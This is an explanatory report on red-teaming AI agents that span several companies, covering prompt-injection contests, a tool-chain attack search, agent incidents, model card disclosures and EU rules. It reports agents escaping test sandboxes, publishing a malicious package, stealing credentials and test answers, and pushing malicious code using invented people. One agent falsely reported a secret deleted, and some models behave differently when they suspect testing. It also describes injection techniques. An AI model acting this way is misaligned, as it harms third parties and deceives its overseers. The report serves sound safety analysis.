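Every company in the table could pass its own tests and the florist could still lose her money. One reason is that each system relies on the one before it. The accounting service can check that a request comes from her assistant, but not what prompted the assistant to make it. The bank then relies on the accounting record. As a result, the contents of a stranger's photo, which has no authority over her money, can look like her own decision by the time they reach the bank.

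Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. *X-AgentRed*, a study from Meta (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds the report, exports it and sends it. The rules allow all five steps, but if someone has tampered with the contact details, an internal report leaves the company.

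To search for such failures, the researchers built a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools. These tools allow about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of five calls, too many to test them all. Their program lists each tool's preconditions *P* (what it needs before it can run), its effects *E* and the harms it could cause. It links tool *i* to tool *j* if at least one effect in *E*ᵢ can satisfy a precondition in *P*ⱼ. For example, it links a tool that creates a document to a tool that shares one.

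The program starts from a tool that could cause harm and follows random links backward to build a sequence. It then writes a harmless user request and a setting in which that sequence could go wrong, for example because of a planted instruction. If the agent gets stuck, the program revises the earlier steps. If harm occurs, it swaps in other tools to look for related failures.

The table shows, for each model, the share of 250 scenarios that ended in harm. STAC and TRACE are older methods in which a language model proposes the steps itself.

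| Model running the agent | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |

The program designed the scenarios to go wrong, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. On Claude Opus 4.8, X-AgentRed and STAC differ by only four scenarios (19 against 15), which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the 30 services, so the experiment would miss any bug in a real service that the model didn't imitate. Even the best method used only 41.5% of the tools on average, leaving the rest untested.

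Responsibility is split as well. The bank followed a valid order, the accounting service made an authorized change, and the assistant's maker relied on somebody else's model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings for agents that interact. One organization may govern all of them, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Only the first setting lets one organization repair any part that fails. In the other two, it increasingly depends on people it can't instruct.

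Finally, companies update their parts separately, so any of them can make the assistant maker's last test out of date without warning. A new model can change the results a lot. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model. About 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks first found on Gemini 2.5 Pro inflate its figure, but they made up at most 14% of the set. The update helped here, but a customer who had tested the old model couldn't have known that without testing again.

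### Public competitions

The attacks came from a contest on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people try to break AI systems for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest there, in which one attacker, posing as an ordinary user, got an assistant to open another patient's medical records. In the newer contest, the attacker was an outsider who controlled only part of what the agent read, like the person who forged the florist's invoice.

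In the three-week contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI grader scored the answer. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

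| Kind of agent | Scenarios | Where the attacker could write | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tools through text | 18 | Messages, reviews and other text that tools return | 4.82% |
| Operates a computer through screenshots | 8 | Sidebars, ads and other parts of a web page | 3.13% |
| Writes code | 15 | Comments, settings files and descriptions of changes | 2.51% |

On average, instructions on a screen worked less often than instructions in text, but the reverse was true for some models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% of attacks through screenshots succeeded, compared with 8.9% of attacks through tools. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. A company that tested these two models only with text would have underestimated the risk of letting them operate a computer. The contest included no photographs or voice messages, so it provides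 no direct evidence about the florist's invoice.

Overall success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks on every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so even a 0.5% rate leaves a model exposed to repeated attacks. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which is a small number for someone who can send emails automatically.

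Attackers may not need to know which model an assistant uses. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. However, none of the attacks found on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

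Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit on how often a single-message attack would work. The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker usually wouldn't have. But they couldn't follow up after the agent responded, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The contest also used simulated or prewritten replies instead of real outside services, so it measured how well models resist hidden instructions but didn't test how real companies' products behave when connected.

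Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A new three-week contest, sponsored by Reflection and other AI developers, is closer to product-level testing because it targets the software that companies ship around their models.

### Agents with different owners

In these contests, each agent worked for one user. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a messier experiment, in which six agents with several owners interacted with people and one another for two weeks. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers built them with OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, and connected them to the chat service Discord and to Proton email accounts. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make them fail.

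In the study, an agent's owner sets it up and controls it, its provider is the company that supplies the model, and everybody else is a non-owner. One non-owner complained about lost emails and said he was short of time. The agent, called Ash, gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

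A third case shows why testers have to check each company's system separately. Someone other than Ash's owner told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could no longer use the program, but the message was still in the mailbox on Proton's website.

The agents also resisted some attacks, refusing to help fake an email's sender and rejecting some attempts at manipulation. The study can't show how often attacks succeed or fail, because it reports individual cases and no rates. The agents were early versions that often broke down, and they had unusually free access to their own computers. The study is still useful as proof that such attacks can work, since the researchers got private emails out of an agent that wasn't theirs using only ordinary conversation.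 The researchers leave open who would be responsible for the damage.

Some agents have interacted with strangers' agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that many agents are built to trust what they read there, so a few people could steer large numbers of them without their owners' knowledge. Testers could not ask all those owners for permission to test this.

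### A failure that crossed company lines

The best-documented case happened during one of the exercises Anthropic uses to measure its models' hacking skills. In these exercises, which come from an outside partner, Irregular, the model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which the prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did.

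Inside the fictional network, the model found instructions for installing a software package that didn't exist on PyPI, the real public library of Python software. It published a malicious package there under that name. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent out login details that the model used to get further into the company's systems.

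As with the invoice, each organization saw only part of what was happening. Anthropic had written the prompt and assumed that the environment was sealed. PyPI's automatic checks removed the suspicious package, but people who had already installed it weren't alerted by the removal. The security company apparently trusted packages from PyPI enough to run them where they could reach real login details. Anthropic discovered the case only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations. The two it initially managed to reach hadn't noticed.

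Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but withdrew that explanation in September (Anthropic, 2026). It had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. These barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Sealing the environment would have prevented the damage, but the model's behavior was also a problem.

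Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Testing systems whose owners haven't agreed

A company or the florist can permit attacks only on its own systems, but a realistic test would also involve systems that others own, such as the bank's or PyPI's. Testers must therefore choose between imitations of those systems, which may behave differently, and the real internet, where a mistake affects people outside the test.

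AI models can escape a sealed test environment. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had done so during a hacking test by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. The models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

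Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the break-in on July 20. So for at least four days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by an AI agent but didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI didn't know that its models had carried out the attack.

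The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. AISI deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and invented people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

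AISI had the developers' permission to test these models without their usual filters, but GitHub and the project's maintainer had not agreed to the testing. They were also the last safeguard, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Impossible tasks seem to make such escapes more likely. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board during the incident. AISI found that mistakes in its own setup had made some runs look unsolvable within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs that had a solution within the rules.

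The European Commission may soon have to decide whether such tests fall under its rules. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, though this could slip to January. In October it asked them whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU. The AI Act has a research exemption, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A strict reading would give companies a stronger reason to contain their tests and ask permission, but it might also make them less willing to run realistic tests or report what went wrong.

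### Ways to test together

Contracts are the simplest place to start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions the company now asks outside testers to accept if they use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should block internet access by default, check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, make sure the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the run live. These conditions protect third parties but remove much of what makes a cross-company test realistic.

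A contract can also grant permission. For example, the accounting service could give named testers dummy accounts and agree in writing that the testers may attack those accounts. But if every pair of 30 services needed its own contract, they would have to sign 435 (30 × 29 / 2). If each service signed with one host instead, they would need 30.

That host could also run a shared test environment, with working copies of each service and invented customers. Jung and colleagues' 30 services are a start, but a language model made up their replies. Copies supplied by the companies would contain more of the real bugs, but the companies would have to keep updating them and might not want competitors or testers to learn how their systems work. Google already has a closed imitation of the internet for testing agents, but it is for Google's own use.

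Joint exercises could test the real systems. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, approved security firms attack a financial company's live systems with its consent, using the methods of real criminals. Large US airports must stage a full-scale emergency drill at least every three years, with airlines and rescue services. In an AI version, the companies behind the florist's assistant could agree on a day, send a forged invoice through the real chain with a small sum of test money, and see who notices and whom they call. That would test the kind of communication that took days between Hugging Face and OpenAI. But such exercises take months to plan, and each one tests the chain only as it is that day, though its parts may change every week.

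Incident sharing costs less and covers real failures. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses and removes the names before sharing them, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people. AI has no reporting system as established as this. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. But its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a short AI-generated summary that mentions only three of the four incidents.

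Companies have shared more in private. EU officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had informed the Commission before going public. After the Gray Swan contest, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received all of them. Companies running tools would benefit from such data too, but sharing it more widely makes it more likely to reach attackers. Sharing also depends on people recognizing what they have found. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board, but the people handling a related security problem in July didn't know what it meant.

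A neutral tester would need access to several companies at once. The closest so far is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It worked with Redwood Research to investigate OpenAI's incident, has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's, and is discussing a review with AISI. Anthropic's agreement gives METR transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. But METR conducts these reviews after the fact, at the invitation of the organization under review, and relies mainly on that organization's records. The reviews don't give METR the right to examine PyPI or the security company's scanner.

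A permanent neutral tester would have to hold login details, unreleased models and knowledge of unfixed flaws from many companies, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. It could also lose control of an agent, as AISI did. A host that starts with dummy accounts and copies of services would carry much less of that risk, and could add real systems one at a time as their owners agree. Gray Swan already does part of this job, but its partners are mostly model developers and government institutes, while the florist's assistant also depends on an accounting service and a bank.

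## What published reports, standards and laws cover

The florist's chain of messaging app, assistant, accounting service and bank is one of an enormous number of possible combinations. No company can test them all, so it matters which ones companies choose, what they publish about them, and whether any rule requires them to do more.

### Counting the combinations

Text, sound, images and video can be mixed in 15 ways, counting each one alone. Both the input and the output of a system can be any of these, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 pairings. A company that checks five products for ten kinds of harm has 225 × 10 × 5 = 11,250 combinations to test.

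Testers need about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%, by the same reasoning as for OpenAI's 39 extremism prompts. Testing 11,250 combinations this way would take 3,375,000 runs. At one minute per output, a person would need 56,250 hours to check the results, or about 27 years of full-time work.

That count combines a criminal user, an outsider who plants instructions and a user in distress into one case. Counting them separately triples the number of runs to about 10 million. The count also leaves out languages and covers only four kinds of output, although Google DeepMind publishes model cards for robots, which produce movements.

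However, many of the combinations don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts all four kinds of input but returns only text, which leaves 15 pairings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists six places where people can use it, including the Gemini app, the note-taking product NotebookLM and the API. With ten kinds of harm, that makes 900 combinations and 270,000 runs. A large company could certainly automate these runs, but it would have to rely on automated graders for sound and video, where they are least reliable, and start again after each update. Google's list of Gemini model cards has 16 entries dated 2026.

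Even 300 test runs without a successful attack only put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks like those tested. An attacker that adapts, as MM-Plan did against GPT-5, can still succeed.

### How testers choose

Most developers start with the worst harms. OpenAI worked out the steps an attacker must complete to cause severe harm in cybersecurity and biology, and put safeguards at each step. Its automated search before GPT-5.6 focused on jailbreaks that could defeat those safeguards. Starting with the worst harms makes sense if a biological attack could kill thousands of people, but it means a few combinations, mostly involving text and code, get nearly all of the effort.

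Developers also reuse past failures. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built its main safety test from difficult conversations in its products, choosing ones that its existing models did not yet handle well. It dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. But a product nobody has used yet has no past failures to reuse. Google never released speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash, so outside users could not have shown Google how they would abuse it.

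Google also uses one model's test results to draw conclusions about later models. It sets an alert threshold below each level of ability that it considers dangerous, and calls the gap a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Google tests early if it detects a big jump in ability. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more heavily in that area.

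The buffer works for abilities that improve gradually, such as writing code, but it would work badly for a new modality. A text model that gains a voice can impersonate someone on the day it launches, and its predecessor's scores would not predict this. The buffer also covers only severe risks, so it doesn't apply to whether an image filter catches fake nudes.

Software engineers have a more systematic method called pairwise testing. They test a subset of combinations in which every pair of choices occurs together at least once, so that, for example, each harm is tested with each product and each kind of input. In the example above, 225 well-chosen combinations are enough, which cuts the number of runs from 3,375,000 to 67,500.

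Pairwise testing finds failures that depend on one or two choices, but it would probably have missed Grok's. The worst of that abuse required a stranger's photo and a typed request as input, a picture as output, sexual content, and an account that posted its replies in public. The 225 combinations are only 2% of the total, so a failure that requires one exact combination has about a 1 in 50 chance of being tested. Pairwise testing could still help a company find the simpler failures and leave its experts more time for the complicated ones.

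### What the newest cards report

The table is based on the card, or the part of a card, that covers each modality. A blank means that the developer did not publish the item there, though it may still have done testing.

| Model and document | Modality | Automated score | Human red-teaming described | Red-teaming results given | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Text and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, for automated attackers | Gray Swan |
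| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Images in | Yes | | | |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | Speech in and out | Yes | Yes | In words only | |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 (2026) | Images out | Yes | One expert's review | In words only | |
| OpenAI, Sora 2 (2025, since closed) | Video and sound out | Yes | Yes | Only as an automated test | |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Whole model | Yes | Yes | Passed Google's thresholds | Section on outside testing |
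| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Text and images in | Change only | Yes, for the whole model | In words only | |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Sound and video in | | Yes, for the whole model | In words only | |
| Google, Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Video out | | Yes | | |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Text and tools | Yes | Yes, with biology teams | Yes | UK AISI, Frontier Design, METR |
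| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Images in | | | | |
| ByteDance, Seedream 4.5 (outsiders' report, January 2026) | Images out | Yes | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Automated scores are common, but red-teaming results are rare outside text. The only rows that name outside testers concern text and tools, where the main worries are cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that misbehave. Developers may well have hired outsiders to test images and voices, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live, but the reports don't name them.

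#### OpenAI

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the most detail on text. It reports jailbreak results with 95% confidence intervals, which OpenAI's image cards lack. Half of the prompts in each of those tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so a good score can't come only from having learned that attacker's style in training.

A second test uses attackers that change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the *n* attempts allowed. This is much stricter than averaging over attempts and closer to what a patient attacker would experience. Both tests ran on the model without the product's filters.

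OpenAI published far less on image input, where it ran its usual fixed test. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and outside jailbreak testing for the launch but doesn't separate images from text, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried to jailbreak Astra with a diagram or a photograph.

Astra is also no longer OpenAI's strongest public model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced its successor in November.

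#### Google

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually clear that its numbers come from "automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming". But it gives only the change from Gemini 3 Pro, which was 0.10 percentage points for typed text, 0.11 for several languages and 0.33 for images. Without a starting level, readers can't tell whether the 0.33-point change was between 99.9% and 99.6% or between 60.3% and 60.0%.

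The model accepts text, images, sound and video, which makes 15 possible kinds of input, counting each alone and in combination. Google published results for only two of them, text alone and images with text, and none for sound or video.

Google covers the red-teaming in one paragraph. Its specialist teams tested the model by hand and passed their main findings on to the developers. Google says the model met its launch thresholds for child safety and did about as well as its predecessor on content safety in general. It doesn't publish the thresholds, so readers can't check whether the model met them. Google also reviewed the answers flagged by the automated test by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This shows that the errors in the automated scores are about as large as the changes in those scores.

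Gemini 4 Argon followed in October with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The red-teaming result in the model card is that it "satisfied required launch thresholds", the same phrase Google had used in February. thezvi also found some scores impossible to interpret, and complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

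Google's long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is mostly useful for severe risks. Its contents list has an entry on independent external testing in general and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a limited group of security specialists in late October. Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no separate entry for Carbon, even though the list included an update from November 5.

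#### Anthropic

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is widely available and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to approved organizations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model before release.

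Anthropic's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also describes a biology exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

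These results come from a human exercise and include failures. The table has nothing comparable for pictures or voices. The exercise measured how much the model helps experts, but not whether the model's safeguards hold.

Anthropic's September card for the 5.1 models has no heading on image input safety, so the row is blank. The card opens with the models' cybersecurity abilities, which much of the 5.2 coverage is also about.

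#### ByteDance and Alibaba

Unlike the other documents in the table, the one in the last row comes from outside ByteDance. Researchers led by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, which also covers ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It tests Chinese and American models side by side, which no developer's card in the table does. The remaining columns don't apply because outsiders can't describe ByteDance's own red-teaming.

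### Similar numbers, different tests

OpenAI and Google have both published results on attacks from Gray Swan's contests, and the results look very different. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives 0.7% for Argon and zero for Carbon.

OpenAI's figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeds, based on 1,810 selected attacks. Help Net Security doesn't mention the number of attempts behind Google's. If 0.7% is the chance for a single attempt, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in 15 is

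1 − (1 − 0.007)^15 ≈ 10%

which is slightly worse than Astra's 8.5%. So a rate that looks twelve times lower could describe about the same resistance. The two companies may also have used different attacks from the contests. Carbon's zero is a good sign, but without the number of attacks there is no way to calculate how high its true rate could be.

Models' awareness of being tested also affects every score in the table. Anthropic found that both 5.2 models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which it says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. thezvi reports that Argon's awareness of tests also rose sharply, with mixed evidence on how much this matters. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a thoroughly tested combination would look safer than it is.

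### From models to products

OpenAI and Google organize their reports differently. OpenAI publishes separate cards for some finished products, such as ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, and covers others in appendices. On September 29, for example, it added a section on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, to the Astra card. Google mostly publishes one card per model. Google (2026) writes that it red-teams both its models and its products, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers all six places where the model runs without giving a result for any of them.

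An older Google document, the 2025 *Imagen 4 Model Card*, makes the division explicit. Google writes that it evaluated the image generator "at the model level" and expected more testing as the generator went into products. That order is sensible, but the card is what the public gets, and it describes the stage before the product exists.

OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where unclear instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It counted how often the models did something unintended, such as buying something without permission or leaking data. OpenAI ran each model twice, once with no special instructions and once with a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. ChatGPT uses this policy by default.

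| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A one-page policy cut unauthorized transactions by four-fifths for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that builds its own shopping assistant on Sol and leaves out the policy could get the higher rate in the first column, while readers of a card that reports only the default setting would expect the lower rate in the second. Astra depends much less on the policy, so it is safer when a developer omits the policy. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

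Anthropic's results for the 5.2 models include data from products in use. In early testing across its chat app, coding tool and office assistant, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm that by itself, because the count includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that the filter should have let through.

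### Interaction with other systems

The incidents of 2026 have already changed what the companies test. After agents met on an unauthorized message board during OpenAI's hacking test, the company built an imitation message board, filled it with bad instructions and gave agents an unrelated browsing task. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

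OpenAI says none of these tests measures how often agents contact other agents that belong to the same user and run in the same copy of Codex, its coding tool. It had noticed this happening inside the company. The tests also use only OpenAI's agents, so they provide no evidence about an OpenAI agent that receives a message from a Google or Anthropic agent.

Anthropic similarly added a section to its Mythos 5.2 card on the models' tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, after Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI library. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

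These tests are better than nothing and respond to real events, but they check for failures that have already happened and use simulated versions of outside systems.

### What standards bodies ask for

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security flaws in software, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on October 20, 2026. The manual covers "models, applications, multimodal interfaces, and AI agents." It sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

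The phases come from ordinary security testing and fit the florist's assistant fairly well. Testers would agree on limits, find out which services the assistant uses, and list every place where a stranger's words or pictures can get in. They would then send the forged invoice. In the persistence phase, they would check whether the attack lasts, for example because the false bank details stay in the accounting records after the florist deletes the photo. Most AI red-teaming stops at the first harmful output, so this phase adds a check that it usually lacks.

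OWASP also emphasizes reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, and the phrase "satisfied required launch thresholds" provides neither. But the manual is voluntary guidance on how to test a system, so it can't determine who should test a chain that six organizations share.

By February 2026, MLCommons was already expanding its AILuminate benchmarks to address the lack of common scores. Microsoft, a contributor, says the expansion is meant to support "multilingual, multicultural, and multimodal evaluation".

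If the benchmark succeeds, readers could for the first time compare companies' models on images or speech with the companies' cooperation, though it would not replace red-teaming. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each currently warn against comparing scores even between their own cards.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been drafting a document on red-teaming, as part 7 of their 42119 series on testing AI. A standard could set details that testers now decide for themselves.

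### What EU law requires

OWASP's manual and AILuminate are voluntary, while the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to qualify, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must evaluate these models, which includes red-teaming, or in the Act's words "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

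The duty to carry out adversarial testing applies to the model and is meant to address systemic risks. The Act's preamble lists "novel or combined modalities" and access to tools among the things that can raise such risks, but the article itself doesn't mention images, sound or video. Under the Commission's guidelines, a large image or video generator can count as a general-purpose model, but it must undergo adversarial testing only if it also counts as a systemic risk.

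A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It goes further than the Act on several points:

| | Modalities | Integration into products | Interaction with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Names combined modalities as a factor in systemic risk | Developers must give information to companies that build on their models | That information covers how the model works with outside hardware and software |
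| Code of practice | Tests in the modalities relevant to each systemic risk | Tests should match the expected use, including tools | Lists access to tools and other AI systems as a source of risk |
| OWASP's manual | "Multimodal interfaces" | "Applications" | "AI agents" |
| AILuminate expansion | "Multimodal evaluation" | | |

Every signatory to the code has to assess four systemic risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Red-teaming for the first three mostly involves text, code and tools. Harmful manipulation could well include a persuasive synthetic voice or a fake video, but the code is about manipulation on a large scale, so it does not obviously cover a cloned voice used to steal from one person.

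The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluations could fill more of the last column in the table. However, Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties.

The Act separately requires companies whose systems generate synthetic sound, images, video or text to mark the results so that software can recognize them. This rule applies regardless of systemic risk. The marks should be robust as far as is technically feasible, and a company can hardly know whether a mark is robust unless someone tries to remove it, so the rule indirectly calls for a kind of red-teaming. But marking only helps people recognize fakes, and doesn't prevent a fake nude from humiliating the person it shows.

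### What nobody has to test or publish

Under the AI Act, developers keep records of their adversarial testing, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Developers who follow the code have to publish a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The EU could therefore see what is behind the blank Google left for sound and video, but neither document guarantees customers or outside researchers the same access.

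None of the rules and standards described here requires a developer to include red-teaming results or information about outside testers in a public card. The automated scores in the table are also available largely because companies chose to publish them, and a company can drop or change a test from one card to the next.

For some rows there is no clear duty to red-team. Speech is the best example, because GPT-Live-1's weakest results on real recordings concerned emotional reliance, which is not one of the code's four compulsory risks. Sexualized pictures of real people and a cloned voice used against one family are also outside those four. Other laws punish some of these harms after they happen, and Britain's planned defense for authorized testers would permit testing for some of them but not require it.

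The rules also leave a gap for products. Article 55 requires the model developer to do adversarial testing, but a small company that builds an assistant on that model usually doesn't inherit this duty. It receives documentation about how the model connects to other software. The Act sets tougher requirements for products in areas it considers high-risk, such as hiring and credit, including protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. In 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those requirements, and an assistant that pays a florist's invoices might not be in a high-risk area.

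None of these documents clearly assigns responsibility for combinations of several companies' systems. The model developer has to describe how its model works with outside tools, the assistant's maker can follow OWASP's eight phases for its own system, and the bank has its own security rules, but nobody has to test the whole chain with the forged invoice.

The most specific duty to produce figures on a product came from a privacy case, in which X Corp. and xAI promised Canada's privacy commissioner a yearly audit of Grok. The audit covers one image tool in three products and includes an outside auditor and figures, which is more than any row in the table includes for generated images. But the duty binds only one group of companies, which agreed to it only after the deepfake scandal.
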